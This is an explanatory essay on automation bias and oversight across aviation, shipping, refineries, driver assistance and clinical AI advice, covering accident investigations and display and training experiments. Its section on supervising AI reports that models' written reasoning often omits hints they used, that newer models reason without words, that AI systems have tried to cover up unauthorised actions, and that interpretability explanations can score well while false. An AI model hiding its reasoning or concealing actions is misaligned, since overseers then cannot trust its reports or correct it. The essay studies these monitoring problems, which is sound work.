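On Air France 447, the autopilot disconnected with a warning and left the co-pilots to fly the aircraft, so they can't be accused of failing to monitor it. If the pilot flying followed the flight director's crossbars instead of his other instruments, that was automation bias, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. The Lion Air crew could not check a function they had never heard of. A stronger case for complacency could be made against Boeing and the FAA, which examined the function less than its risk warranted, though this stretches a term meant for people supervising a machine in operation. Investigators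 still disagree about how much the pilots contributed. American and French officials complained that Ethiopia's final report on flight 302 contained too little about the crew's performance.

The label better suits the 2009 crash of a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 near Amsterdam. During the approach, a faulty altimeter led the autothrottle to close the throttles and keep them closed, as if the aircraft were about to touch down. The speed fell well below its target, in plain view, before a stall warning alerted the crew, and the aircraft crashed short of the runway. A glance at the airspeed takes a second and can prevent a crash on approach, so more checking was clearly worthwhile.

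Even there, the crew had reason not to worry about the closed throttles, which they expected because they had joined the descent path from above and needed to slow down. The mode label was wrong for that height, but the simulator studies show that pilots can look straight at a wrong label without taking it in.

Mumaw and Billman report that in all 18 events the Commercial Aviation Safety Team studied, attention had moved away from the flight path before the crew lost awareness. In some, a pilot had decided to do something else, such as paperwork. The analysts also found poor understanding of the automation, ineffective alerts, invalid data and weaknesses in airlines' safety culture, most of which would go unaddressed if an investigator blamed only complacency.

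### When nothing has failed

The automation may not have failed in these accidents. Air France's autopilot disconnected, as designed, when the airspeeds disagreed. MCAS responded to the reading it received as Boeing had programmed it to. The 747 that stayed level in VNAV ALT was following its instructions.

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson argue that researchers have defined failure carelessly. A very narrow definition leaves out events in which automation harms people without breaking down, which they illustrate with three aviation cases. A very broad one counts almost any trouble near a machine, so a theory about "failure" makes no specific predictions. They propose a classification of failure mechanisms for experimenters to choose from. The definition matters in the dispute over whether more automation makes failures harder to handle,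 because critics of Jamieson and Skraaning's nuclear experiment had objected that its automation never failed.

The argument is persuasive for the 737 MAX, because an experiment in which an aid stops working would reveal little about a pilot struggling against software that works as programmed on false data. But it doesn't apply to the nuclear result, because the automation there didn't mislead anyone.

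Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, emphasizes that automation that works as designed can still lead to an accident if the display gives pilots an incomplete idea of what it is doing. This explanation fits VNAV ALT and the Turkish autothrottle well but MCAS less well, because a clearer label would have meant little to pilots who had never learned that the function existed.

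Others doubt that a single classification is enough. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, points out that it becomes harder to say where a failure lies as the boundary of the system widens. The MCAS failure, for example, could be placed in the sensor, the software, the manual or the approval process. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, suggest also sorting cases by Rasmussen's levels of skill, rule and knowledge. On that scheme, the Lion Air pilots' repeated trimming was skill-based behaviour that kept the aircraft flying for a while, but they did not recognise which rule applied. A remedy aimed at their handling skills would therefore not have addressed the problem.

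### The flights nobody investigates

Accident reports are detailed, but they describe only the flights that went wrong. Sarter cites a 1994 statement by US investigators that inadequate monitoring contributed to more than 80% of accidents. To interpret that figure, we need to know how often crews monitor inadequately on flights that end safely.

Suppose that lapses occur on 80% of accident flights and 40% of safe ones. A flight with a lapse is then

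(0.80 / 0.40) / (0.20 / 0.60) = 6

times as likely to end in an accident as a flight without one. If lapses occur on 80% of safe flights too, the ratio is 1, and the lapse tells an investigator nothing about the cause. The pilots who left 40% of mode changes unchecked in the Amsterdam simulation suggest that lapses are common, although missing one label is a much lower bar than whatever investigators counted as inadequate.

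Pilots also prevent accidents, which then don't appear in accident records. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which advised the FAA, found that pilots frequently deal with hazards and equipment problems before they become serious, and that the aviation system relies on them to do so. For example, the crew who saved the Lion Air aircraft the day before would have attracted little notice if it had not crashed on its next flight.

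Automation has also prevented accidents. Airliners with electronic displays and flight management computers have had much lower fatal accident rates than earlier jets, and terrain warning systems have made it far rarer for crews to fly a sound aircraft into a mountain. Engines, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades, so nobody can credit the whole decline to automation or its displays. But a case against easy displays based only on Kegworth, Air France 447 and the 737 MAX would omit the many flights on which a clear display or a timely warning prevented an accident.

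## Does the same happen on ships, in plants, in cars and with AI advice?

Ships' officers also steer by electronic maps, and a wrong one led a cruise ship aground. On the night of 10 June 1995, the Royal Majesty hit a shoal near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on its way from Bermuda to Boston. None of the 1,509 people on board was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The officers thought they were 17 nautical miles (31 km) away, in the shipping lanes, and the map on the bridge showed the ship on its planned track until it struck. NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traced the error to a loose antenna cable, which had cut off the satellite signal on the first day of the voyage.

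### A map without satellites

The GPS receiver lost its signal about 52 minutes after the ship left port. It switched automatically to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's heading and speed since the last known point and so misses drift from wind and current. The receiver chirped for one second. From then on, its small screen showed "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", meaning it had no valid satellite position. The screen was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch sat. All the watch officers knew what the letters meant. They copied positions from that screen every hour, but all testified that they had not seen the letters.

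The map on the console looked the same as before. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to read that mark. They had expected a GPS receiver that lost its satellite signal to send blank positions or none at all.

An alarm should have caught bad positions. The autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate, a, compared it with the receiver's position, g, and sounded the alarm if

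|g − a| > 200 metres

g was independent of the ship's own instruments only when it came from satellites. Otherwise it came from the same compass and speed log as a, so the two agreed however far the ship had drifted.

The officers' manual check had the same flaw. The master required them to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the positions from the GPS receiver. The ship also carried Loran-C, which uses radio stations on land and gave the correct position at the site of the grounding. The ship had drifted 17 miles in about 33.5 hours, an average of half a mile an hour. Near Bermuda the officers expected the two systems to differ by up to a mile, and at that average rate the drift alone would have exceeded this after two hours. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems late on the second afternoon and found them about a mile apart. The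 error was probably around 14 miles by then. NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking.

That evening the chief officer saw a radar target about where and when he expected the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 15 miles away. He could not identify it by eye because of the setting sun, but he told the master that the ship had passed the entrance buoy.

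The second officer, who took over at eight, never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had. He later said he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported high red lights and then blue and white water dead ahead, and he acknowledged each report but did nothing. The red lights came from radio towers on Nantucket and were not normally visible from the lanes. His radar was set to a range of 6 miles, and the 12-mile setting would have shown the island. Someone had also left the depth alarm at zero, the harbour setting. At its usual setting of 3 metres, it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

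The NTSB wrote that the officers were "sailing the map display". The accident is better evidence than most that an easy-to-read display can outweigh what people see for themselves, because the second officer gave the displayed position as his reason for reporting a buoy he had not seen. It is still evidence of too much trust in automation, since nothing in his testimony suggests that he thought he could navigate by intuition. The accident also can't show that the map format was to blame, because the officers believed the plain row of coordinates in the chart room just as readily.

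Their experience had also taught them to expect a different kind of failure. Buildings or the ship's own structure sometimes blocked the satellite signal for a few minutes, which made the map jump about and usually set off the loud position alarm. The crew called this "chopping". It gave them quick, clear feedback, but only about failures that were easy to see. A few months before the accident, the company had moved the antenna to reduce chopping, and the crew complained about it much less. After the move, the antenna cable ran where people could trip over it, though the NTSB could not establish what had pulled it loose.

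### How officers use electronic charts

Electronic charts have since replaced paper on many ships. The standard system, ECDIS, shows the ship's position continuously. For MAIB's *Application and usability of ECDIS safety study* (2021), British and Danish accident investigators jointly interviewed 155 users and observed them at work on 31 ships in European waters in 2018. Earlier investigations had found that crews did not use ECDIS as designers and regulators intended.

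The Danish agency's edition, DMAIB's *ECDIS application and usability*, explains that officers relied on the system because its position is nearly always right and it gives a warning when it loses its satellite signal. Officers who checked the position by taking bearings seldom found a discrepancy, so some thought the check was counterproductive. Only those who had experienced a gap in the chart data, or satellite trouble without a warning, fully understood the reason for checking.

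Frequent alarms had a similar effect. In narrow waters the system sounded so many that officers either disabled them or accepted them without checking the cause. The habit seems to have carried over to the open sea, where alarms were rarer and a lone officer was more likely to need them. The investigators cite a 2019 survey by a shipowners' insurer in which 45% of respondents, and 60% of third officers, agreed that crews silenced alarms without investigating.

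Many officers did like checking the ship's position by laying the radar picture over the chart. If the radar echo of a coastline matches the coastline on the chart, the position is probably right. Radar doesn't depend on satellites, so this is the independent comparison that the Royal Majesty lacked. It is also much quicker than entering bearings with a trackball, which one master called a headache. By the square-root rule for how often to check, a method that takes a hundredth of the effort is worth using ten times as often. Some port inspectors nevertheless insisted on the older method.

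The study recorded officers' opinions and habits, so it doesn't show how often they would miss a wrong position. But carelessness seems a poor explanation for the lack of checking. The officers had learned from thousands of uneventful hours that checking was a waste of time, and their satisfaction with the radar overlay suggests that many would check if checking were easy.

### Texas City: a level below the top of the scale

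The Royal Majesty's officers trusted a position that was no longer being measured. At BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005, a level transmitter was still taking measurements, but the liquid had risen above its range. Workers were filling a distillation tower 170 feet (52 metres) tall, and the transmitter could measure only to about 9 feet above the bottom. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the transmitter was reading about 8 feet and falling when the liquid was at around 158 feet. The tower overflowed, a cloud of vapour ignited, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

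The transmitter worked by buoyancy. Inside it hung a cylinder, and as liquid rose around the cylinder, the upward push on it increased. Once liquid covered the cylinder completely, more liquid made no difference, and the push depended only on density. If ρ is the density of the liquid and ρ₀ the density for which someone calibrated the instrument, the reading for a fully covered cylinder is

ρ/ρ₀ × 100%

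Hot liquid is less dense than cold. If heating lowers the liquid's density by 20%, the reading falls from 100% to 80% while the tower keeps filling. A reading stuck at 100% might have made an operator suspicious, but one that drifts down into the normal range looks like a sign that the tower is settling into operation.

The falling level reading was inconsistent with the flows. Workers pumped liquid into the tower for about three hours without removing any, so the level had to rise. But the control system showed the inflow and outflow on separate screens and did not calculate the balance. Even a rough mass balance would have contradicted the level reading, which is a strong practical argument for showing a plant's constraints together. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the operators' instruments did not measure how much water was escaping.

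A better display might not have been enough. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound, the operators were tired after weeks of twelve-hour shifts, and crews often filled the tower above the instrument's range during start-up because they feared that too low a level would damage the furnace. Because they expected a high level during start-up, signs of one alarmed them less than they should have.

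The reliability of modern instruments may make such mistakes harder to catch. In Control Global's *Have today's highly reliable instruments led to blind trust* (2022), the engineer John Rezabek describes a crew who saw the pressure difference across a reactor rising and cut production to bring it down, but the reading was wrong. He recalls that operators used to be quick to dismiss an instrument that disagreed with their idea of the process, and thinks the new generation is less likely to question the screen.

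Modern transmitters are accurate enough for engineers to calculate a small pressure difference by subtracting one large pressure from another. Rezabek mentions a difference of only 2.5% of each transmitter's full scale. An error of 0.1% of full scale in one transmitter would change that difference by 4%. Both pressures would still look normal, and an operator who sees only the calculated difference would have little reason to suspect it.

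Rezabek's column is one engineer's opinion, illustrated with one incident, and doesn't show how often operators are wrong to believe an instrument. The incident is the opposite of Kegworth, where pilots who had learned on older aircraft to ignore vibration gauges ignored a good one. In both cases people seem to have judged an instrument by the record of its type. Rezabek suggests comparing readings with a computer model of the process, but worries that an operator with two conflicting figures would not know which was right and might simply follow a routine.

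### Drivers who saw the obstacle

Drivers of partly automated cars have an advantage over ships' officers and plant operators because they can see the hazard through the windscreen. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues tested whether seeing the hazard is enough to avoid it. In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers had to supervise a highly reliable automated car. After half an hour, the car in front pulled out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a large rubbish bag.

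Reminders got the drivers to watch the road and hold the wheel, but 21 of the 76 drivers in the main analysis (28%) still hit the object while looking at it. The researchers had explicitly told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. They concluded that the drivers who crashed had expected the car to deal with the object, and that engagement depends on understanding when to act as well as on looking.

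This experiment separates expectation from attention better than any of the accidents can. The 747 pilots who looked at a false mode label may not have taken it in, but it is hard to believe that someone could stare at a car in the middle of the lane and not notice it. But the test track may have exaggerated the effect. People in an experiment can reasonably assume they will be kept safe, and a driver on a real road might run over a rubbish bag rather than swerve. The experiment also did not vary the car's display, so it does not show whether the display created the drivers' expectation.

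Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars*, review the displays of cars that steer and control their own speed but need constant supervision. Some Teslas draw the surrounding vehicles and lane markings that they detect. Carsten and Martens think this builds trust but does little to prepare the driver to intervene, because the driver must compare the drawing with the road to find out what the car has missed. Studying the drawing also takes the driver's eyes off the road.

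Another weakness of simpler displays was that their signals were easy to miss. In the Volvo S90 and the Mercedes E-Class of the time, a steering-wheel symbol turned from green to grey when the steering function was on but not working properly. A driver who was watching the road, as instructed, would notice the change only by chance. On the Royal Majesty, too, the designers had put the indicator of a mode change where someone doing the job would seldom look.

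Carsten and Martens make an argument about design, but they did not test whether drivers trusted one screen more than another. There is some experimental evidence that showing a system's uncertainty helps. Tove Helldin and colleagues (2013) had 59 drivers use a simulated automated car in snow, and showed some of them a continuous indication of how well the car could cope. Those drivers trusted the car less and took over faster when they had to, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. This suggests that a display can show drivers when to pay attention. But the experimenters had programmed the indication to fall as the car got into difficulty, and a real car's display may indicate that the car can cope when it can't.

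Carsten and Martens want car displays to follow the principles of ecological interfaces, which they summarise as "reflexes are to be preferred over reflection". That suits much of driving, where there are only seconds to act, but the summary leaves out half of Vicente and Rasmussen's case, which was that the display must also support reasoning when an event is new. A driver has hardly any time to reason and so must rely almost entirely on recognising the problem, and the test-track drivers failed to recognise that the car would not brake.

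The limits of these systems are hard to learn from use. Carsten and Martens point out that a car may handle one situation and fail in a similar or even identical one. In January 2025 the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, which was investigating fatal crashes involving Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system, described one such limit. At 62 mph (100 km/h) or more, the cruise control was designed to ignore stationary objects its sensors reported, to avoid needless braking for false detections at long range. A driver whose car had often braked for stopped traffic at 50 mph could reasonably but wrongly expect it to do the same at 65.

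NHTSA had found a similar gap between drivers' expectations and the system's capabilities when it closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024. In more than half of the frontal crashes for which it had enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds before impact. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 156 metres in that time. The records don't show whether a driver was looking at a phone or was watching the hazard and waiting for the car to stop, but the test-track study shows that some drivers do the latter.

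### Clinicians with bad advice

An operator usually can't check AI advice by looking through a windscreen or applying a law of physics. A doctor may have an X-ray, but consults the AI because the X-ray is hard to read. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out the irony that designers build many such systems to improve on human experts and then appoint human experts to catch the systems' errors.

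Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight. The person must be able to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, be in control of their own actions, and want to reduce the risk. The second condition, which they call epistemic access, is the one a display can help with. It means knowing what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would do. They say the evidence on whether people manage this is mixed, since some studies find that operators catch automated systems' errors and others find that they follow the errors or override correct advice.

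Explaining an AI model's advice is the obvious way to help people understand it. In a 2023 experiment, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose the cause of acute respiratory failure in hospital patients, with and without help from an AI model. Some clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. In some cases the researchers deliberately biased the model, for example to favour pneumonia in older patients. Without AI, the clinicians got 73% of diagnoses right.

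| Advice from the model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Normal, no explanation | +2.9 |
| Normal, with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Biased, with heat map | −9.1 |

The biased model's heat maps highlighted areas that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, so clinicians could see evidence of its fault on the screen. The bias had lowered their accuracy by about eleven points, and the heat maps restored only about two, a difference that was not statistically significant. About two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that such models could be systematically biased. A clinician who does not know this may see a highlighted collarbone as a minor oddity and not as a reason to discard the advice.

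The table also shows why a user might never discover the problem. If all errors matter equally, AI advice with heat maps improves average accuracy unless it is biased in more than 4.4/(4.4 + 9.1), or about a third, of cases. A hospital that monitored only its average results could therefore be satisfied with a model that regularly misled its staff about one group of patients.

Training and fluent language do not obviously remove the effect. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Each doctor received six written cases with advice from the language model GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors scored 73%, while those whose advice had no deliberate errors scored 85%. The study had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better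 alone. GPT-4o is now an old model, but newer models could make over-reliance worse because people would see fewer errors to learn from.

Both experiments measured the clinicians' performance, but not whether they felt able to judge the advice by intuition. The results show that experts can follow bad advice within their own field, and that an explanation does not reliably prevent this.

### Where does an AI model's competence end?

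Engineers can usually say what a plant is for and what conditions they designed it for, even if they cannot list everything that may go wrong. They can plot the steepest climb an aircraft can sustain, but nobody can plot a comparable boundary between the questions a general AI model will answer correctly and those it will get wrong. A slight change of wording may affect whether the answer is correct, and two questions that seem equally hard to a person may not be equally hard for the model.

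One partial solution is to show several answers when the model is uncertain. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the system offers a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If the set has one answer, the system decides. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, this led to more accurate decisions than letting the person choose freely.

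But the 90% is an average, and it holds only if new cases resemble those the designers used to set up the method. If a hospital begins to see a new disease, the right answer may be missing from far more than 10% of the sets, and a doctor who must choose from the set cannot pick it when it is missing. The method therefore measures uncertainty only for cases within its design envelope, and it does not show the user which cases fall outside.

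Some AI work has built-in constraints. A program has to pass its tests, a set of accounts has to add up, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. A supervisor can rely on these checks much as an operator relies on the mass balance, provided that the AI has not written or altered them. Medical advice or a summary of a long document has no such check, so the supervisor has to go back to the patient or the document.

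### Can a supervisor read a model's thoughts?

Unlike a plant, a language model that reasons step by step writes a running commentary in plain English. A supervisor can read the reasons an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser) gives for deleting a file, but those reasons may leave out what mattered. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints to the right answer into test questions and looked at cases where a model had used the hint. In those cases, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39%.

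Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that he and others at Anthropic increasingly worry that newer, more capable models may do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This matters in practice because Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey proposes inspecting the model's internal activity directly.

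That activity consists of long lists of numbers, so someone has to translate it. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a tool that uses two copies of a model. The first turns a list of numbers into a short text, and the second tries to recover the numbers from the text alone. Anthropic cannot check directly whether the text is accurate, because nobody knows what the numbers mean, so it counts a text as good if the second copy can rebuild them well. The usual score is

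1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt numbers) / (variance of the originals)

A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, reports a test of whether a text must be true to score highly. The test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Training normally begins with another AI's guesses about what the model might be thinking as it reads a passage. The experimenters trained one version on ordinary guesses and another on deliberately false ones. They then had a third model judge how many claims in the resulting texts were true of the passage.

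| Guesses used at the start | Final score | True claims before main training | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The version that began with falsehoods scored almost as well, although over 99% of its claims were false. One likely reason is that even false texts usually included the correct last word of the passage, and that word contains much of the information needed to rebuild the numbers. The second copy may also have learned to decode regularities in the falsehoods.

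The Royal Majesty's alarm had a similar fault. Both checks compared two parts of one system, and those parts could agree well even when the operator received wrong information.

The result is not conclusive. Qwen2.5-7B is small and dated, and the experimenters trained their tool on a fifth of the usual number of documents. Anthropic's own version for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 did better, with 64% of claims about a passage's theme judged true, though only 24% of claims about details. The experimenters also added a nonsense sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every starting guess, and training removed it from the texts before an eighth of the main training was over. A claim that is true of a passage may still be false about what the model was thinking, which is harder to test.

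A supervisor can still use such texts as leads. If one indicates that the model may have detected that it is being tested, an investigator can change the test and see whether the model behaves differently. The danger is that the supervisor may read the texts like a colleague's explanation, because fluent sentences don't seem to need interpreting the way a column of numbers does.

### Display, mental model or attention

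These cases went wrong in different places, although most accidents involve more than one.

| Case | Did the display fail? | Was the mental model wrong? | Did attention lapse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Majesty | Yes, the map gave no sign of lost satellites | Yes, the officers expected a GPS failure to be obvious | Yes, they missed "DR" and did not follow up the lookouts' reports |
| Texas City | Yes, the level was false and the flows were on separate screens | Probably, since a falling level seemed believable | Unclear, though the crew were tired |
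| Test-track drivers | Not tested | Yes, they apparently expected the car to act | No, they were looking at the object |
| Clinicians with a biased model | Partly, since the heat maps showed the fault in an obscure form | Often, since most did not know about such bias | Not measured |

One way to weigh the causes is to imagine correcting one at a time. A loud, continuous GPS alarm would very probably have saved the Royal Majesty even with the same officers, because it would have gone off within an hour of leaving port. At Texas City, a display of the mass balance would have given the crew about three hours to notice the contradiction. A better view of the obstacle would not have helped the 21 drivers who were already looking at it.

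The columns are also connected. The officers formed their idea of how GPS fails from a display that had always made failures obvious, so they expected an alarm and had less reason to look at the receiver. Investigators will find a lapse of attention if they begin with the unread letters and a design fault if they begin with the autopilot's software. The NTSB named both, along with the officers' training, in its finding of probable cause.

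## Which displays and training keep trust in line with capability?

A remedy for overtrust should make operators reject more wrong advice without making them reject more right advice too. Overall accuracy can hide whether a remedy does this. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out that if an AI system is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise their accuracy, even if they are no better at telling good advice from bad. The most useful experiments therefore include cases where the system is wrong, and report how often people rejected wrong advice separately from how often they accepted right advice.

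### Showing what the automation is doing

Designers often try to correct trust through transparency, which here means showing what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Engineers also use the word for nearly the opposite, automation that works so smoothly that users don't notice it. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes the first sense as "seeing into" the automation and the second as "seeing through" it. According to *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), emails between developers and the regulator show that the designers of MCAS, the software involved in the 737 MAX crashes, deliberately chose the second kind.

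*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three simulator experiments that tested the first kind with licensed nuclear operators. In two of them, automation controlled individual components, and the displays showed its activity next to the equipment concerned. Operators with these displays responded faster to disturbances, detected more deviations and found the work less complex. Operators also rated their own situation awareness higher when spoken messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

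In the remaining experiment, an automatic agent started up the whole plant from cold, and the operators had to step in if it was interrupted. Extra screens showed what the agent had done and was doing. They gave no clear benefit when something went wrong, and operators who had them detected fewer deviations and checked the plant less. The screens may have drawn their attention away from the plant. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending transparency from components to agents.

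Most of the other evidence comes from people with less expertise. The review by van de Merwe and colleagues covers 17 experiments and finds a generally favourable trend, usually without extra workload, but 12 of them used students or other non-experts. Nearly half the experiments followed a model with three levels of transparency: the automation's goals, its reasoning and its predictions. Skraaning and colleagues found the evidence for that model unconvincing, partly because researchers had applied it inconsistently.

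### Do people catch more wrong advice?

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment in which 131 students chose one of two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. They had to weigh travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery, and allow for conditions such as rain on the route. An automatic adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

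With low transparency, the students saw how much importance the adviser gave each factor. With high transparency, they also saw graphs of its calculations. When the adviser was wrong, the graphs contained evidence of the error, such as having no symbol for rain when the map showed rain.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Time for a correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low transparency | 86% | 72% | 11.7 seconds |
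| High transparency | 91% | 73% | 10.7 seconds |

The students accepted more right advice without accepting more wrong advice, so the graphs helped them tell the two apart. But they also became more inclined to agree with the adviser in general, and they still failed to reject 27% of its wrong recommendations. Across 100 missions, high transparency produced about four more correct choices, nearly all on missions where the adviser was right.

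Wrong advice also left the students worse off than no advice. In practice missions without the adviser, they had chosen correctly about 83% of the time. If the rates in the table stayed the same however reliable the adviser was, the students would do better with it and its graphs than without it only if it was right in a fraction r of missions such that

0.91r + 0.73(1 − r) > 0.83

This requires r to be above about 56%, or above about 79% with low transparency. Transparency would therefore make the adviser useful over a wider range of conditions, but it would not protect the students if the adviser became very unreliable. These thresholds are only rough, because the students would probably grow more sceptical as the errors mounted.

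Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) found similar results in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, which pooled six experiments with this kind of task. High transparency led people to accept more correct advice and decide faster, but not to reject more incorrect advice. In the two newest experiments, students could also choose when to see the graphs. They asked for them on only 41% of missions, and having the choice did not make their use of the advice more accurate. They did not ask for the graphs more often when told that a mistake on a particular mission would cost them more money.

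*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* likewise found that explanations made people follow right advice more often but did not significantly help them override wrong advice. This may be because the explanations described how the AI had reached its conclusion but gave no further evidence about the car. The students choosing vehicles, by contrast, could get such evidence by comparing the graphs with the map, but that took more effort than reading the graphs as reassurance.

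A simple explanation beforehand may help more. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), 72 students steered a simulated ship away from collisions. They had learned a rule to pass behind the other ship, which usually meant turning right. In an earlier experiment, people had often refused an aid's advice to turn left. The researchers changed the aid to take the rule into account and told the students that it did. The students accepted 72% of the correct advice about turns, up from 66% in the earlier experiment, and 68% of the wrong advice, down from 85%.

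A good remedy should produce that pattern, but the comparison is weak. The two groups took part in different experiments, the aid had changed, and each new student received wrong advice only four times. These students also accepted wrong advice almost as often as right advice.

### Showing uncertainty

Automation can also show how likely its advice is to be right. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tried this in 2006 with pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But many of the pilots who saw its confidence rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

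In the vehicle experiment, about half the students saw a confidence label with each recommendation. "Highly confident" recommendations were right 90% of the time and "somewhat confident" ones 60%, and the students knew these figures. Even "somewhat confident" recommendations were right more often than not, so rejecting them all would have produced more errors than accepting them all. The labels were most useful for deciding when to check a recommendation.

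The students responded to the labels, but *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found no overall gain. They rejected 74% of wrong advice with the lower-confidence label but 64% with the higher-confidence one. Students without labels rejected 73%. So the labels made confident mistakes harder to catch, even though they were accurate on average.

Confidence figures can also be badly calibrated. In a second ship experiment, Pharmer and colleagues showed half of 56 students a confidence percentage with each recommendation. On the hardest problems, the aid was right about 59% of the time but displayed 65% to 69% confidence. On the easiest, it was always right but displayed only 75% to 80%. The display therefore made a gap of about 40 points in reliability look like about ten. Students who saw the figures accepted 61% of wrong recommendations, compared with 51% for those who did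 not, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) found in one test that giving people feedback on their trust did not make them use automated advice more accurately either.

### Showing limits and invalid data

An automated system's confidence figure is least reliable outside the conditions the system was designed for, because the system calculates the figure from the same model and data as its advice. Designers can instead show how close the system is to the limit of its control, which it can often measure directly.

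In the earlier example of a tank under automatic control, the controller hid a leak of 1 litre a second by raising the pump's output from 4 litres a second to 5. The pump's maximum is 8. If the leak then grows by half a litre a second every hour, the pump will reach its limit in six hours. An operator who sees only the tank's level has no warning until it begins to drain, but a graph of the pump's output over time would show the problem early enough to leave most of those six hours to act.

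On China Airlines flight 006 in 1985, one of the Boeing 747's four engines lost power at 41,000 feet, and the autopilot counteracted the uneven thrust until it no longer could. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled and fell more than 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. The position of the control wheel had shown how much the autopilot was correcting, but the crew were occupied with the engine. A display that shows when automation is near its limit would have to be conspicuous enough for operators to notice while dealing with the problem that pushed it there. The snow-driving experiment by Helldin and colleagues suggests that such a display can work, since drivers who saw how well the automation was performing took over faster.

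Displays should also distinguish "safe" from "unable to tell". On Air France 447, the stall warning was silent in both cases. An indicator with three states (stalled, not stalled and data invalid) would at least have removed that ambiguity. But a third state helps only if people notice it, and nobody noticed the letters on the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver.

### Experiencing failures in training

Warning people that automation can fail is easy, but letting them experience a failure seems to work much better. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students to supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system with an automatic aid that detected and diagnosed faults. They warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to check it. For half the students, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults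 during training.

In the test, the aid reported nine faults correctly and then missed one. Among students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced such failures in training. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the figures were 22% and 18%. After one failure, the first group did almost as well as the trained group, but in a power station the first failure might cause an accident.

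The students also learned a narrow lesson. At the end of the test the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of them followed it, with no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, people who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during training then checked its diagnoses more carefully, but did not check more when it was silent. People seem to learn about the kind of failure they have met, which limits how far this training can prepare them for unanticipated events.

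Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) repeated the experiment in *Misuse of automation* with 88 students who had first passed a test on diagnosing faults without the aid. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, 20% of the students who had never seen it fail followed the diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had. Whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times in a row beforehand made no significant difference.

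Only 11 students made the error. Six had not looked at every relevant reading. The other five had, but four of them seemed not to have taken in what they saw, so a rule that operators must open the right screens would not have helped those four. The results suggest that training can reduce automation bias considerably, even if, as *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded, it cannot prevent it.

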